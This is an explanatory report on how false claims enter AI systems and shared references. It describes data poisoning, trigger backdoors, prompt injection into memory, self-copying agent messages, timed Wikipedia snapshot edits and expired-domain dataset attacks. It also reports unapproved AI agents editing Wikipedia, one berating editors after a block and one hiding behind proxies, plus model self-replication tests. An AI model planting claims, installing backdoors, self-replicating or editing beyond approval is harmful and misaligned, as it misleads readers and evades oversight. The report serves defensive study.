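# Hostile information in AI memory: poisoned data, self-copying messages and control of shared knowledge

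## How an AI system comes to hold a claim, and who can change it

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and chatbots, AI search summaries and AI coding assistants all run on one. Their answers to factual questions depend on text that people and, increasingly, machines wrote earlier. Some of this text shaped the model during training, and the rest comes from a web search, the system's saved notes or another AI system when it answers. Anyone who can add to this text has some influence over the answer, though most contributors write in good faith. A planted claim is a false or slanted statement that someone puts where an AI system or its users will later take it for ordinary information.

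### The four stores

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that store what the model has learned. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers scrape much of that corpus from the public web, so in principle anyone who can publish a web page can influence the weights. Some datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, that an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content. Later training stages use smaller datasets, partly from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that some of those contractors are adversaries. Nobody can open the weights file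 and delete a sentence, so what gets into the weights stays there while the model is in service unless the developer intervenes. The developer can retrain without the offending documents, train further on corrected text, or try unlearning, a set of methods for removing the influence of chosen training data. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attacks on unlearning have recovered data that a model had supposedly lost.

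A system that uses retrieval, by contrast, looks up documents when it answers and puts them in the model's context, the text the model processes as it writes. A new document can therefore change what the system says without any retraining, whether or not its author is honest. In February 2026 a reporter posted an article on his own site declaring himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours, according to The News' *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*. A page like that has influence only while it stays online and the search tool keeps choosing it, so taking it down or no longer ranking it is a fairly simple remedy. Google's spam rules now prohibit manipulating AI answers, according to India TV News' *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*.

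Many assistants also have persistent memory, which consists of notes or files that they save in one session and read in later ones. Both the user and the assistant can write to this memory, and outsiders exploit the assistant's ability to do so. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants build their notes from web pages, emails, documents and the output of other programs. An outsider can therefore plant an entry without access to the memory, by writing a text that leads the assistant to note something down. That entry can then influence every later session that retrieves it. The owner can easily delete the entry once they find it, but Dash and colleagues see no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where an entry came from, so the owner has little to search by.

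The remaining store is the messages that agents send one another. Agents are AI systems that act through tools, for example by browsing, writing files or sending messages. When agents share a job, each message enters the recipient's context, so any agent on the team can write there, and so can anyone who has taken control of one. A message disappears when the recipient's context is cleared, unless it has been saved elsewhere. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, built messages that agents saved to their memory files and passed on. Removing such a message requires cleaning those files as well as ending the session.

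Text also moves between the stores. A message becomes a memory entry, a chatbot's answer becomes a forum post, and a crawler collects the forum post for the next model's training. A claim can therefore move from the store that is easiest to clean to the one that is hardest to clean.

### Five steps, with an invented medicine

Take an imaginary blood-pressure tablet, pelorvane, whose leaflet forbids alcohol. Somebody wants people to think that the two are safe together.

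1. The claim is *written*: an article on a health site states that pelorvane and wine mix well.
2. It *survives checking*. A moderator, a spam filter or the program that cleans training data could have thrown the article out, and none does.
3. A system *reads* it, either because a crawler collects the page for training or because a chatbot retrieves it when a patient asks.
4. The system *believes or obeys* it, and tells the patient that a glass with dinner is fine.
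5. Someone or something *copies it onward*. The patient repeats the advice on a forum, or the assistant files it in its notes. Each copy starts again at the first step, with a new author and no visible tie to the original article.

The chain can break at any step, so an experiment that covers one step shows little about the whole chain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) divides the training route into similar steps: the text is injected onto web pages, gets captured in the crawl, survives data preparation, and resurfaces in a conversation. Researchers who put poisoned documents directly into a training set assume that the early steps have succeeded. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) makes this criticism of all the earlier work it reviews.

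One real case went through all five. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition, bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen time. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she put the word on a few blogs and wrote preprints (papers posted without peer review) under the name of a fictitious author at a fictitious university. She admitted in the papers that they were made up and thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, but nothing filtered the papers out. Chatbots began to suggest the condition, though usually only after ruling out allergies and conjunctivitis and after the user had mentioned screens. Then three researchers in India cited the preprints in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

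Osmanovic Thunström thinks that this citation made the models more confident in the disease. That is plausible, but she gives no before-and-after measurement. It is also unclear whether the models got the claim from their training data or from live web pages. She designed the test around Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive used in many training sets, but she also notes that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. Tangermann notes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that Cureus has retracted the paper and the two preprints are offline. These steps should correct a chatbot that was reading the pages, but they don't change a model that had already trained on them.

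### Belief, trigger, instruction

"Believes or obeys" covers several mechanisms, and the security literature has separate names for them. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wishes. A backdoor is one possible product of data poisoning: behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is in the input. Prompt injection involves no training at all. It is text in material an AI system reads that the system treats as an instruction to follow, and it works because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, these models receive data and instructions through the same channel. (Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) also speaks of "poisoning" when an attacker corrupts memory or retrieval at the time of answering.)

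A model can give wrong advice about Pelorvane in each of these ways. Suppose it has learned from many articles that the drug is safe to take with alcohol. This false belief needs no trigger and may affect answers to questions that don't mention alcohol, such as a request for a heart patient's weekly meal plan. A model with a backdoor gives the correct warning to every tester and omits it only when the trigger phrase appears. In a prompt injection, the model may have the pharmacology right, but a retrieved page contains a hidden instruction to leave out the warning.

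These problems therefore need different remedies. Teaching a model the truth about pelorvane does not help against an injected instruction, because the model was not mistaken about pelorvane. The instruction stops affecting the model once its text leaves the context, unless the system has already copied it into memory. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor, and safety training may not remove it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites a demonstration by Hubinger and colleagues in which deliberately installed backdoors survived clean safety training.

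It is debatable whether a model "believes" anything, but *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) offers a working definition. It treats a claim as more deeply believed the more the model uses it in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. The researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter model false claims in two main ways: through a persuasive prompt, and through further training on 40,000 synthetic documents written as though the claim were true. Both methods got the model to apply the claim. When a second model argued against it, the prompted model often abandoned the claim, while the trained model mostly kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Training was less effective for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

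This suggests that text in a model's context has a shallower hold than text in its weights. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when a small model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. This is somewhat reassuring, because a reader who sees the source can check it. But training can weaken this habit. Sutradhar and Roger trained the same model on documents about ten thousand false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the prompt, and then tested it on new false facts. The share of answers to simple questions that acted on the prompted fact without mentioning its source rose from 9% to 86%.

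Direct questions also don't reliably show what a model will do with a claim, because a model can answer them badly and still mostly decide correctly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 statements for each target. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of cases. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight city cards. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements.

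The opposite error is more worrying. At half the dose, 63 of the smallest model's decisions flipped from the true capital to the false one, and 26 of those involved facts it still answered correctly when asked directly. Later training on the truth restored the facts, but not the decisions built on them. These tests mostly used small models in an artificial game, and the size of the gap may not carry over to the systems people use. Even so, a corrected model that answers a direct question about pelorvane and alcohol correctly may still produce unsafe meal plans.

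### The writers

Some people do this for fun or as protest. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community devoted to data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. It also reports that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Marketers have a steadier, commercial motive. A consultant quoted by The News says anyone can publish a blog ranking their own product first and expect AI systems to repeat the ranking. This can work even for products that don't exist. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) cites a March 2026 South China Morning Post story about a fake fitness tracker that chatbots in China treated as real. States can pay for campaigns that last years, and at home they can order publishers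 and search companies to change what they show.

An AI agent can also plant claims. If an attacker has hijacked it through prompt injection, the aim is still a human one, and the agent is a tool with useful permissions, such as access to a company's email account. There is much less evidence of AI systems planting claims in pursuit of their own aims. Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote the aim into the first agent's instructions themselves, and only note that such ideas could arise without anyone designing them.

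Automation improves any writer's chances of getting a claim accepted. It requires network access that lets a system post, edit and send as well as read. The system can then write faster than human moderators can review, and using many accounts allows it to make many attempts and makes one author look like a crowd. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a written claim has an even chance of getting through each of the next three steps (checking, reading and belief). A single page then succeeds one time in eight, while at least one of twenty independent pages succeeds about 93% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a filter that catches one copy will probably catch the others, so a careful writer varies the wording. Repetition can also help at the belief step. Dash and colleagues describe assistants that treat a repeated statement as important when they condense a long session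 into notes. Huge volume is not always necessary, though. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports experiments in which 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor.

### Copied text and copied software

Different kinds of copying go by similar names. A computer worm is a program that spreads by exploiting flaws in other machines, and patching the flaws stops it. An AI system can also copy itself by moving its weights to another computer and starting them up there. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI capabilities, tested this in May 2026. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the researchers told models to replicate and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable machines. Within a year, the success rate of Anthropic's models at completing the full replication process had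 risen from 6% to 81%. Outside experts thought this was closer to automated hacking than to machine life, and doubted that anyone could move a very large model through a monitored network unnoticed.

A planted claim spreads without copying model weights or breaking into a computer, because the receiving system's job is to read. The lie about pelorvane fits in a sentence, whereas the weights that one Palisade agent copied came to about 119 gigabytes. The spread of a claim can still look like the spread of a program. Vassilev and colleagues use the word "worm" for an email that instructs an AI mail assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the address book, but no program moves from one computer to another. Each assistant stays where its owner installed it and does the copying, so a defender who looks for foreign software will find none.

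## Inserting false claims into Wikipedia and other shared reference works

Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit, attracts planted claims because so many people and systems use it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, says in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) that Wikipedia has more than 67 million articles in over 300 languages and is one of the highest-quality datasets for training language models. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but AI developers have long treated Wikipedia as high-quality training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model. Later training sets are far larger, and Wikipedia makes up a smaller share of them,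 such as 1.5% of a public corpus called the Pile.

### How volunteers check an edit

Suppose someone adds a sentence to the article on pelorvane, the invented blood-pressure tablet, saying the drug is safe to take with wine. Software checks the edit first. An edit filter logs or blocks changes that match a list of conditions, and ClueBot NG, in service since 2010, uses machine learning to detect vandalism. These tools easily spot swearing or a deleted paragraph, but a calm, footnoted sentence about a drug interaction looks like an ordinary contribution.

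Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can also protect some pages so that only established accounts can edit them. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, notes that newer editors may need approval from a more experienced editor before posting a new article. Because these rules depend on who is editing, a patient person can satisfy them by making harmless edits for a while.

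After that, the defence depends on somebody noticing the false claim. Patrollers review every new article, according to *TomWikiAssist*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia. Changes to existing articles get attention mainly from volunteers who follow the list of recent edits or watch particular pages. Wikipedia requires a cited source to contain the claim it supports, so anyone who doubts the sentence about pelorvane can check its source. Anyone can also undo the edit, because the site keeps earlier versions. In Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25*, the librarian Diana Park describes this process as peer review.

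Volunteer editors quickly repair the damage they notice. Carlini and colleagues searched 18 months of English Wikipedia edits for comments that marked a reversal. About half of the reversals came within five minutes and 90% within a day. But the sample contains only edits that somebody reversed, so it doesn't show how much damage volunteers miss.

Fluent text with footnotes puts the most strain on the source check. The best evidence comes from Wiki Education, an organisation that brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, many of them students. It ran 3,078 of their articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, and Pangram flagged 178. Some of these cited sources that did not exist, which is easy to discover. Most cited real and relevant sources, but Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that more than two-thirds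 of the flagged articles failed verification because the cited source did not contain the claim. About half the staff spent a month reviewing the 178 articles, probably far longer than the students had spent writing them. The students were not trying to deceive anyone, but a hostile writer would have the same advantage, because a footnote that takes seconds to produce may take an hour to check.

### Training copies that keep a reversed edit

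Reversing an edit repairs the live page, but developers often train on copies. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 how an attacker could get a change into a copy before anyone reversed it. At the time, Wikipedia discouraged developers from crawling the live site and directed them to snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia that it publishes at regular intervals. The program that made the snapshots worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article and change the text shortly before. Even if a volunteer soon reversed the change, it would remain in the snapshot and in any training set built from that snapshot.

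The researchers didn't try this on Wikipedia because they thought it would be unethical. Instead, they used their estimates of snapshot times and the speed of past reversals to calculate that an attacker who made one well-timed edit to every English article would get 6.5% of the edits into the snapshot. Bans and limits on editing speed would stop anyone from working on that scale, but somebody targeting a single article could try more than once. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimate for the most exposed edition was 25.3%. Smaller editions are quicker to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict, and training sets in those languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

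Carlini and colleagues also calculated the cost of poisoning a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses, by buying listed domains that have expired. LAION-400M and COYO-700M each list hundreds of millions of images with their captions, and each developer who uses a list downloads the images again. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either dataset for $60. To see whether people still downloaded from old lists, the researchers bought expired domains from ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then trained a model on their own altered copy of LAION-400M. Changing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, was enough to make the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

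Address lists are fairly simple to fix. Maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash for every image, which is a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. A download program can then discard any image that no longer matches its hash. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them, and the most popular download program gained an option to check hashes. Three datasets released later had no hashes. The check discards a lot of data, which may explain some of the reluctance. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their originals, and many of the others had probably just been resized or saved in a new format.

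Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over a full day, which they estimated would protect about 89.5% of them from a single edit made at random. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the reversals that trusted moderators make in the meantime, though this only helps against false text that somebody reverses. It would not work for Common Crawl, the general web archive, which has no moderators. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged that the snapshots were vulnerable, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to them.

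### Hoaxes that nobody reversed

Between 2012 and 2022, an editor who called herself Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles about medieval Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, and much of their content was fiction. She was a housewife fluent in neither Russian nor English. By her own account, she ran Russian sources through translation software, filled the gaps from her imagination, and then wrote more articles to support what she had invented. One article described the soil composition and refining methods of a silver mine at Kashin, a real town where the mine never existed.

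Her articles looked properly sourced because they had footnotes and many of the cited works existed. Some did not exist in the form she cited, such as a Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's 29-volume history of Russia that nobody had made. She claimed a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to support her edits, including one on which she posed as a doctoral student at Peking University. A veteran editor gave her an award in early 2022. Reviewers on the Chinese edition gave her article on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people featured article status, a mark of high quality, and editors translated it for the English, Arabic and Russian editions.

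A novelist named Yifan found her out while researching a book. He noticed that the Russian Wikipedia, which should have had the fullest coverage of Kashin, had much shorter articles on these subjects or none at all. Russian speakers he asked for help found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist, and that a reference on medieval mining led to an article about modern automated mines. After he published this in June 2022, volunteers deleted most of the hoax articles within the month but were still working through her other edits a month later.

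Chinese Wikipedia's editors had checked that articles had sources and weren't plagiarised, but not whether obscure foreign-language sources supported the text. Zhemao also didn't need to time her edits to reach training data, because any snapshot of the Chinese edition from those ten years would have included whatever she had written by then.

AI systems can produce the same kind of text in moments. Futurism's *Wikipedia Declares War on AI Slop* describes an article about an Ottoman fortress that never existed, convincing enough that only a specialist in 13th-century Ottoman architecture would be likely to catch it. It is hard to say how long such articles usually last, because the known hoaxes are only the ones somebody found, and some of those became famous partly because they lasted so long.

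### How a false claim acquires a source

Wikipedia's demand for sources can also help a hoaxer, through circular citation. A hoaxer adds the sentence about pelorvane and wine without a footnote, and a hurried health reporter repeats it in a news story. A month later a patroller asks for a source, and another editor finds the story and cites it. Only the hoaxer has lied, but the article now cites a story that took the claim from the article itself.

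A citation loop is difficult to undo. An editor who suspects one has to compare the date of the original edit with the date of the news story, and reporters seldom mention that they got a fact from Wikipedia. Even if the editor deletes the sentence, the story stays online and another editor can cite it again. Bixonimania, the invented eye disease, completed much of such a loop when a peer-reviewed journal cited the fake preprints. Until the journal retracted that paper, a Wikipedia editor could have cited it as a respectable source for the disease.

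Chatbots make these loops harder to see. The Wikimedia Foundation complains in *Quo vadis, Crawler?* (2026) that people who use AI summaries and chatbots are less likely to know where the information came from. A reporter who checks the pelorvane story by asking a chatbot may get Wikipedia's own sentence back and mistake it for independent confirmation. The pages that editors can cite are changing too. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. Much of that text may be accurate, but a page that an AI system generated from Wikipedia is weak evidence that Wikipedia is right.

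### AI-written articles and the rules against them

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, tried to measure how much of the encyclopedia AI was writing. They ran 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 through two AI-text detectors. Because detectors sometimes flag human writing, the researchers calibrated them to flag no more than about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people wrote with AI. One detector then flagged 5.36% of the new articles. Subtracting the expected 1% of false alarms leaves about 4.4%, which they treat as a minimum because detectors also miss AI text.

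Both detectors flagged the same 45 articles, and the researchers read each article's history. Eight promoted a business, a website or something similar. One described an estate in the United Kingdom with supposedly notable former residents, and the moderator who deleted it remarked that the house was for sale. Another eight pushed a political point of view. One user had written five articles on Albanian history, including one about a conflict whose outcome the user had just changed from "Mixed Results" to "Victory" in an existing article. Moderators deleted the articles and banned the user for running several accounts. Other flagged articles looked like the work of knowledgeable people who used AI as a writing aid, so the 4.4% does not measure hostile text.

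That figure is now two years old and predates today's models. A newer one covers only students whom Wiki Education supervises. The share of their contributions that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). The organisation attributes the fall to its training and to the emails it sends students whose text Pangram flags. It also says it has no good way to tell how much AI text Pangram misses, so some of the fall could come from students who have learned to disguise AI text.

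*The impact of AI and fake news on Wikipedia* (2025), a post on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog, lists other signs of AI text that German-speaking editors look for, including invented publications, dead links in brand-new articles and leftover chatbot remarks. The editor who presented the list said that recognising AI text is not an exact science. All of these signs come from carelessness, and a careful writer can remove them.

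English Wikipedia has tightened its rules on AI-generated text in stages. In August 2025 it let administrators delete some AI-generated articles immediately, without a discussion that could take a week. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes one argument for this, that volunteers need to delete bogus text as quickly as others can generate it. Under a November 2025 guideline, editors were not to use language models to write new articles from scratch. A stricter guideline in March 2026 extended the ban to text in existing articles, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use a model for translation, or to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the result and the model adds no content of its own. The German-language edition has gone further, with almost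 two-thirds of participants voting for a comprehensive ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

Software now helps enforce the rules. English Wikipedia added an edit filter for possible AI-generated text in December 2025 and one for possible AI-sourced citations in September 2026. That month it also began to warn users who paste text that still contains a chatbot's hidden formatting data. These measures should save volunteers time by reducing the work that well-meaning contributors cause. But a hostile writer can ignore the guideline and remove the formatting data.

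### Agents that edit on their own

Automated editing is older than language models. Programs have written Wikipedia articles from census tables since 2002, and *Machines in the Margins* reports that they produced over half the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions. Wikipedia allows such bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves.

In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia without that approval, mainly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. Patrollers recognised its prose as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then said it was an AI agent. It ran on Anthropic's Claude model through OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without supervision. The Wikipedian judged one of its articles good enough to pass a casual review. After editors blocked the account, the agent used its discussion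 page, which it could still edit, to accuse them of breaking Wikipedia's civility rules. It is unclear how long the account had been active. The agent described weeks of productive editing in its blog posts, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), but The Wikipedian's dates allow for only a few days.

An editor had stopped the agent with a string of text that triggers a safety feature in Claude. Another editor tried the same string about a week later and it had no effect. There was evidence that the operator had since changed the agent's code, and this kind of defence works only until the operator learns of it. Some editors wondered whether the agent was a person pretending to be a machine. One editor replied that they should proceed the same way regardless, and that anybody in the discussion could probably set up an agent that edited undetected.

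A second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, appeared on 19 March. It used residential proxies, which make traffic seem to come from home connections, and ignored warnings until an administrator blocked it. According to The Wikipedian, neither account was sophisticated or hard to catch, and TomWikiAssist did little damage to Wikipedia.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported edits that it believes were made by agents operated by OpenAI. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, the areas where editors practise, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that the agents could use it to fetch data from other websites. OpenAI said it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity, according to Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms*. The foundation emphasised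 how much effort it took to find the edits and work out who was responsible.

Agents can overwhelm a small site's moderators. On DSEWiki, a little-used wiki for German software developers, agents created nearly 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100, according to the Russian-language news report *Немецкая википедия была лишь «верхушкой айсберга»* (2026).

### What a corrupted AI system could add

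Zhemao got far working alone, but she needed ten years to write some 200 articles, couldn't read her sources, and had to pose as each of her supporters. An AI system with a similar aim, whether its own or a hijacker's, would have fewer of these limits. It could read Russian and keep hundreds of invented articles consistent with one another. It could set up outside websites for the footnotes to cite, and add the same story to many language editions in the same week, so that a reader who compared them, as Yifan did, would find that they agreed. It could also edit at an ordinary human pace, which existing rules against "bot-like editing" were not designed to catch.

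A government with enough money could hire people to do most of this, so the system's main advantage would be its lower cost. That advantage matters a great deal when volunteers do the checking. The system would still need accounts with a clean history, and volunteers who exposed one account could use it to find related accounts and edits, as they did with Zhemao's. Articles on famous people and current wars would remain difficult targets because many editors watch them. Obscure subjects and small language editions would be much easier.

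A corrupted model could also slant articles through the work of honest editors, which no hoaxer can do. The March 2026 guideline lets editors use AI to polish their own prose and to translate. Suppose a popular model has a slant on pelorvane. An honest editor asks it to tidy a paragraph, and it slightly weakens the alcohol warning. The editor is supposed to review the change, but people who trust a tool tend to skim. Across many articles, such edits would come from real, unconnected accounts with good records, so there would be no ring of false accounts to uncover and no one to ban. The edits would also be hard to distinguish from the ordinary mistakes that models make when they edit. This is a conjecture, and an attacker would first have to corrupt a widely used model without its developer noticing.

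AI could also help editors catch false claims. Yifan exposed the Kashin mine by comparing language editions and having people look up the references, and software could do much of that for every article whose sources are online. Wiki Education says it wants automated checks of claims against their sources. Such checks would have made Zhemao's hoaxes far harder, though they would work poorly for citations to printed books that nobody has scanned. They would also need to run on a different model from the one that wrote the text, because a corrupted model might approve its own false citations.

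## From a web page to a trained model

Suppose the false claim about pelorvane and wine is online, on Wikipedia or elsewhere. It has a lasting effect on a model's weights only if a developer collects the page, keeps the sentence and trains on it, and later training doesn't undo the effect. Developers discard most of the pages they collect, but they filter out poor writing and clutter, so a well-written false sentence can get through.

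### The steps from page to chatbot

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers use pages already saved by Common Crawl instead of running their own crawler. Common Crawl stores each page's HTML code but, unlike a browser, does not run the small programs inside it, so anything those programs would have added to the page is missing. Some sites are missing entirely because their owners block crawlers.

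An extraction program then turns the HTML into plain text, keeping the article and dropping menus and other clutter. Next, the text passes through filters that mostly accept or reject whole pages. They remove pages from blocklisted sites, very short or repetitive pages, pages in the wrong language, and pages that a small classifier scores as low-quality. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the surviving text in cleaner prose.

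Pretraining on this corpus produces a model that can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example conversations. In preference training, they take pairs of answers and adjust the model to make the better one more likely. Many also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Developers choose the text for tuning more carefully than the text for pretraining. An attacker who can only post on the web therefore has little chance of getting text into the tuning data, and needs to poison the pretraining data with an effect strong enough to survive tuning.

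### How many planted comments get through

Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington estimated the odds for one kind of planted text, comments under other people's articles, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Comments suit an attacker because software can post them on thousands of sites that the attacker doesn't own. The team's method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

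P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. To measure how much planted text would survive processing without spamming anyone, they took saved pages and replaced the real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the open-source tools behind Dolma 3, a public training corpus. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, but only 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters. The basic rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the language check 40.4% of those, and the quality check 47.1% of the remainder.

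The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) An attacker who wanted 250 planted comments in the corpus, a number used again below, would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. An attacker who first searched the public archive for pages with comment sections could skip the pages without them.

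Automated commenting can handle that volume, but the estimate understates the difficulty because it counts every page with comments as open to new ones. In a larger count from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account, so an attacker with no accounts would need to try roughly 820,000 random pages. A saved page also doesn't show whether a spam filter or moderator would have deleted the comment. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the crawlers and filters of the major AI companies may differ from the public ones they tested.

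They also point out that 0.13% of pages is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison makes the attack sound bigger than it is. An attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, and each success would add only a few dozen words to the bottom of someone else's page, whereas Wikipedia contributes whole articles.

The wording of a comment made little difference to whether it survived the filters. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which had survived, but this did not significantly improve the results. Wording probably matters little because the filters score the page as a whole,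 so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the article above it.

Developers could partly fix this by removing comments before extraction or filtering them separately, though they would lose some useful discussion. They could also compare two crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. Graf and colleagues expect smaller languages to be more exposed, because an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of the online text in those languages.

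### Advertisements and rewritten text

In practice, advertisements don't get text into training data, even though anyone can pay to appear on thousands of pages at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertising network picks an advertisement only when a browser loads the page.

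The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, as some crawlers do. Most slots now filled, but about three-quarters held a frame from another website, which the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. About 6% held text within the page, all of it Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, with none from advertisers. Nobody designed this as a defence against poisoning, and it doesn't cover sponsored articles, which publishers put on their sites as ordinary text.

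Rewriting removes some kinds of planted text much more reliably than others. The team had a language model paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, a trigger phrase attached to harmful questions survived in 6.7%, and claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%. A paraphrase is supposed to drop odd strings and keep the meaning, so it protects fairly well against a crude backdoor but much less against a planted claim.

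### 250 documents and a trigger

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of whether poison from pretraining lasts through tuning. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the corpus. They then used clean data to tune the models into chatbots.

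Three of the four attacks used a trigger. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat private text from its prompt, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth made the model prefer one product over another or get a factual comparison wrong. All except the compliance attack had a measurable effect after tuning, and the gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the corpus was poisoned.

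Poisoning 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus takes a billion poisoned tokens. If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, larger training sets protect larger models. Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model's corpus was proportional to its size, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus.

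Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a run of random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

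Two further tests showed the same pattern. In the first, the team took a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the training data. In the second, the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

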